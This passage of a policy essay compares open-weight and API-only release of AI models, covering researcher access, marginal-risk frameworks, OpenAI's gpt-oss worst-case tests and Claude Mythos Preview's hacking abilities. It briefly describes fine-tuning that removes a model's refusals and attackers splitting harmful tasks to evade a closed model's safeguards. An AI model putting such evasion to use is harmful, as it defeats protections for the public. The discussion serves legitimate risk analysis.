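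### Access in 2025 and 2026

According to Harrington and Vermeulen's survey, in August 2024 many developers let API users fine-tune models, and some subsidised researchers' bills. Researchers often could not get base models, the versions that exist before fine-tuning, or examine the filters around a model. None of the six leading developers shared training data or disclosed how people were using their models. The Mozilla Foundation supported the survey, but none of the survey's eight recommendations was to publish weights. Harrington and Vermeulen asked developers to create structured access programmes for researchers, and asked policymakers to create one with an independent mediator. So they want much the same thing as Shevlane for models that stay closed.

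Most of the more recent evidence concerns evaluators who test a model by arrangement with its developer, often before release. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for them:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts, including to versions without safety training, and switch filters off | Basic information |
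| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see word probabilities | More about its tests and how it deploys the model |
| AL3 | Also read and change the model's internal activity | Detailed accounts of its data, tests and safeguards |

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that companies had provided parts of AL2, and they thought all of it was feasible. They found no case in which outside evaluators had tried AL3's access to internals on a closed model. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only a week or less, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so companies may have given more access than they disclosed.

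Four months later, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) reported in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the field still had not agreed on what "sufficient access" means. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Companies that sign the European code promise evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internals "where appropriate", but this wording is open to wide interpretation. Hurel and colleagues distinguish permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them, and match each kind of access to risks such as theft of the model. Google supported the work, and the paper's emphasis on security suits developers, but Hurel and colleagues also say that strict limits on access have constrained independent researchers.

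Independent critics get much less from these arrangements, because the code's commitments on access are to evaluators, and a developer has no reason to invite someone who wants to prove the developer wrong. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider gave users access to the model's internal states. The academics Shevlane had in mind therefore still lacked the remote tests he described in 2022.

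Critics may also be able to use the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen think the act could cover AI products that those platforms offer. Two campaigning research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, have used it to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Researchers don't need the developer's invitation to make such a request, but records of use would not explain how the model works inside.

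## Marginal risk: dangerous compared with what?

Marginal risk is the risk with an open release minus the risk under a stated baseline, so openly releasing even a dangerous model may add little risk. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a language model that accurately describes viruses capable of causing a pandemic. The same information is on the internet, so researchers who test only the model's answers may reach a different conclusion from those who compare the answers with a web search.

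### Choosing a baseline

Marginal risk includes everything AI adds if the baseline is a world without modern AI. If the baseline is the open models people have already downloaded, a new model counts as risky only when it helps attackers more than those do. A developer choosing between open release and an API needs to compare the harm people could do with the open model to the harm they could do through the API.

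Shevlane's argument depends on this last comparison, and so on how well an API's safeguards work. If attackers can easily talk a closed model out of its refusals, or split a harmful task into questions that look innocent, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask researchers to examine how good the safeguards are. Yet *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary against restricting open models, accepts that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably lower several risks by keeping weights private and filtering what users send and receive.

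### Six steps

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time, such as spear-phishing (scam emails tailored to a particular person).

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer works differently from a state.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Scammers already write these emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. Mail filters catch many scams, whether a person or a model wrote them.
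4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse, given that risk and those defences. If the filters work equally well on AI-written emails, better prose may not produce more victims.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. One of those four was *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, in which Seger and colleagues argued for restricting some models. Kapoor and colleagues assessed its discussion of cyberattacks and found that it also didn't describe the existing risk or the uncertainties.

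Kapoor and colleagues say only that these incomplete studies do not, on their own, establish that open models increase the risk. A developer who wants to publish a model cannot treat the missing evidence as a sign that the risk is low. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly argues that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open models is not evidence that they are safe.

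### Two cases with opposite results

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for security flaws. They concluded that open models added little risk here as of February 2024. Attackers already had tools for the job, such as fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it breaks. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the work with open models. The developer of a closed model would also struggle to police this misuse, because a criminal and a company's own security team may send the model the same request to check code.

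Defenders could use the models too, and researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer. But the conclusion depends on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, that they will pay to use them, and that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The other case was digitally altered sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 of them with older AI techniques. Open image models made the problem much worse. Users can fine-tune one to depict a specific person and pass it to others without technical skill, and many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Developers of closed models can enforce rules against such images, but users of open models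 easily get around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and conclude that the marginal risk is considerable and defending against it seems hard.

The image case is good evidence for Shevlane's first premise, that some capabilities are dangerous if widely available, but weaker evidence for keeping the next image model private, because existing models will keep working whatever a new developer does. Kapoor and colleagues recommend acting against the people who distribute the images and models tailored to make them. Restriction would have done the most good before anyone published a capable image model, but nobody could have pointed to the harm at that stage.

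### What Shevlane had already asked

Shevlane had thought about baselines two years before he wrote the chapter. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. One factor is "counterfactual possession", the possibility that an attacker would get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it independently or learning it from other attackers. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Published weights are especially useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

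Researchers often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same work, or that their own paper adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude both counterfactual arguments and tell researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They also want researchers to judge a whole line of work, because its later versions may be more dangerous. For example, when OpenAI held back GPT-2, one objection was that nobody could steer its text well enough to automate disinformation, but later research began to solve that problem.

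Shevlane was willing to compare a release with what attackers could do for themselves, but not with what other researchers were about to publish. He had a good reason, since otherwise every developer could justify a release by pointing to the others. But each developer decides only for itself. If its rivals publish anyway, a developer that holds back gives up the benefits of openness and may prevent very little harm.

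Shevlane understood the question in 2020, but he left it open in the chapter, so premise 1 still needs more evidence.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is strong evidence that the risk is unacceptable. In August 2025 it found little evidence that open models were materially raising catastrophic risk above the baseline, partly because even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage.

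Shevlane's side can answer that a developer can correct the mistake of keeping a model private but not the mistake of releasing it. Proof of harm may come only after the release, as it did with image models. This is a good argument for a short delay when the possible harm is extreme, but a less convincing one for keeping a model private indefinitely, because the drawbacks of restriction, including lost research, last as long as the restriction does.

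Kapoor and colleagues do not claim that their framework is a complete guide to release decisions. It covers known kinds of misuse and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. It also has no method for weighing the risks of publishing a model against the benefits, or for counting what people lose if the developer keeps it closed. Shevlane and Dafoe also set aside benefits such as economic growth and scientific progress. A developer therefore cannot use either framework to decide what to do with a model that adds some risk and a great deal of value.

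Seger and colleagues took a narrower position than the one many critics of API-only release attack. They wanted developers to withhold, "at least initially", only some highly capable models that they expected in the near future. They thought the models of 2023 arguably fell below the threshold for the most extreme risks, and that society might later become resilient enough for developers to publish even the more dangerous models. Because their case depended on a forecast about later models, evidence that the models of 2023 added little risk neither refutes nor supports it.

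### Many small steps

The choice of baseline becomes harder when developers publish one model after another. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1 per cent when nobody has an open model, and ten companies then each publish one that raises the chance by half a percentage point. Each company compares its model with the one before and considers the marginal risk of half a point acceptable, but together the ten releases raise the chance to 6 per cent.

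In symbols, let R₀ be the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after release number n. The total increase is the sum of all the marginal risks:

Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)

Small increases in risk still add up if the releases continue. The tenth company is right that its own release adds only half a point, because the chance would have stayed at 5.5 per cent if it alone had held back. Shevlane and Dafoe would have it consider the effect of a rule for all ten companies, which is five points.

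Developers often leave it unclear what they are comparing a model's risk with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a review of their safety policies, found them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. Under the second baseline, risk can rise gradually with each new model, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls "risk creep".

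In October 2025, a group of GovAI researchers that did not include Shevlane published *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025). They cite Kapoor and colleagues and agree that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. At least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had referred to this comparison explicitly or implicitly in their safety frameworks. Some of the frameworks would let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones.

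Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's model and safeguards accurately from outside. They add that some harms grow with the number of users, and that attackers might combine two models to do what neither could do alone. They find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Their brief is about safeguards in general and does not settle whether any particular developer should publish its weights. Still, these GovAI researchers accept the critics' concept of marginal risk but reject the baseline that would most easily justify another release.

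### OpenAI's gpt-oss release

OpenAI had to choose its baselines in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI asked about the larger model. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach "High" capability in cybersecurity, or in biology and chemistry. In biology, "High" capability means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions.

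*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the marginal risk of its open-weight model. The researchers acted as attackers with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, which agrees with Shevlane's premise that users who hold the weights can remove the safeguards. The researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, but it still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on most of the company's biology tests and all its cybersecurity tests. In biology it was generally better than three leading Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, but often only slightly.

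The comparison with open models probably exaggerates the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the Chinese models the same training and so underestimated what attackers could do with them. The comparison with o3 may understate the risk. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse harmful requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the closed model by evading its safeguards. If the safeguards on the public version of o3 stop many attackers, publishing gpt-oss added more risk than this comparison suggests.

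Wallace and colleagues conclude that the marginal risk was small, but warn that their results are noisy. They also advise developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels without a clear jump at any one release. OpenAI's question about High capability partly addresses this, since the answer does not depend on which other models are available.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach was "based on a moving target" and that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. The first criticism applies mainly to the comparison with other models. But even the High threshold may offer less protection than it seems to. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High-capability model without comparable safeguards.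 Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

The 2024 finding about cybersecurity needs updating. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the programme as "differential access". In Shevlane's terms, it is a strict use control.

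The public evidence on Mythos Preview is mixed, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

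The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, after the model's release, 21 notable organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim suggests that open models already had some of this ability.

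Kapoor and colleagues assessed only the search for flaws and said that other cyber threats needed separate analysis. The evidence on Mythos Preview therefore does not overturn their finding, but it shows that the finding covers little of the problem. Publishing the model's weights in April 2026 would probably have added considerable risk, because attackers could have downloaded a much better tool for writing exploits than any otherwise available to download.

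A finding of low marginal risk in cybersecurity can also go out of date within a year. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that o3 and every version of gpt-oss failed all of OpenAI's simulated network attacks unless given hints. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The institute's tests were different from OpenAI's.

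In reaching their 2024 conclusion, Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would have better tools than attackers. In 2026, Anthropic helped make that true by giving defenders Mythos Preview first, which it could do only because it had not released the weights.

### When other models are available anyway

Krikorian of Mozilla points out that a laboratory can revoke access only for its own customers. Anthropic can switch off an attacker's account, but the attacker can move to another company's model or download an open one. Many open models are Chinese. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, by August 2025 developers had shared about 160,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

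In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In late 2026 the best open models are Chinese and still only months behind. American companies that keep a dangerous capability private can therefore expect to delay its spread, but probably not to prevent it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want society to rely on many kinds of defence and argue that resilience, which they consider the most neglected, "must become central". Resilience includes repairing software faster in cybersecurity and, as Özcan and colleagues suggest, screening DNA orders in biology. These measures work whatever model an attacker uses. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate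 AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may take money and political attention away from upgrading vulnerable systems.

Restriction and resilience can also support each other. Project Glasswing gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had a similar tool, and a few months may be enough to fix many serious flaws. The delay is much less useful if nobody uses it, or if the repairs take years.

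Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out in 2020 that some weaknesses are much harder to fix than software. Criminals had already used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no company can send out an update that stops people relying on familiar voices to identify a caller. Similarly, some viruses have no vaccine. Against threats like these, a few months' delay may achieve little, but resilience may also come too slowly.
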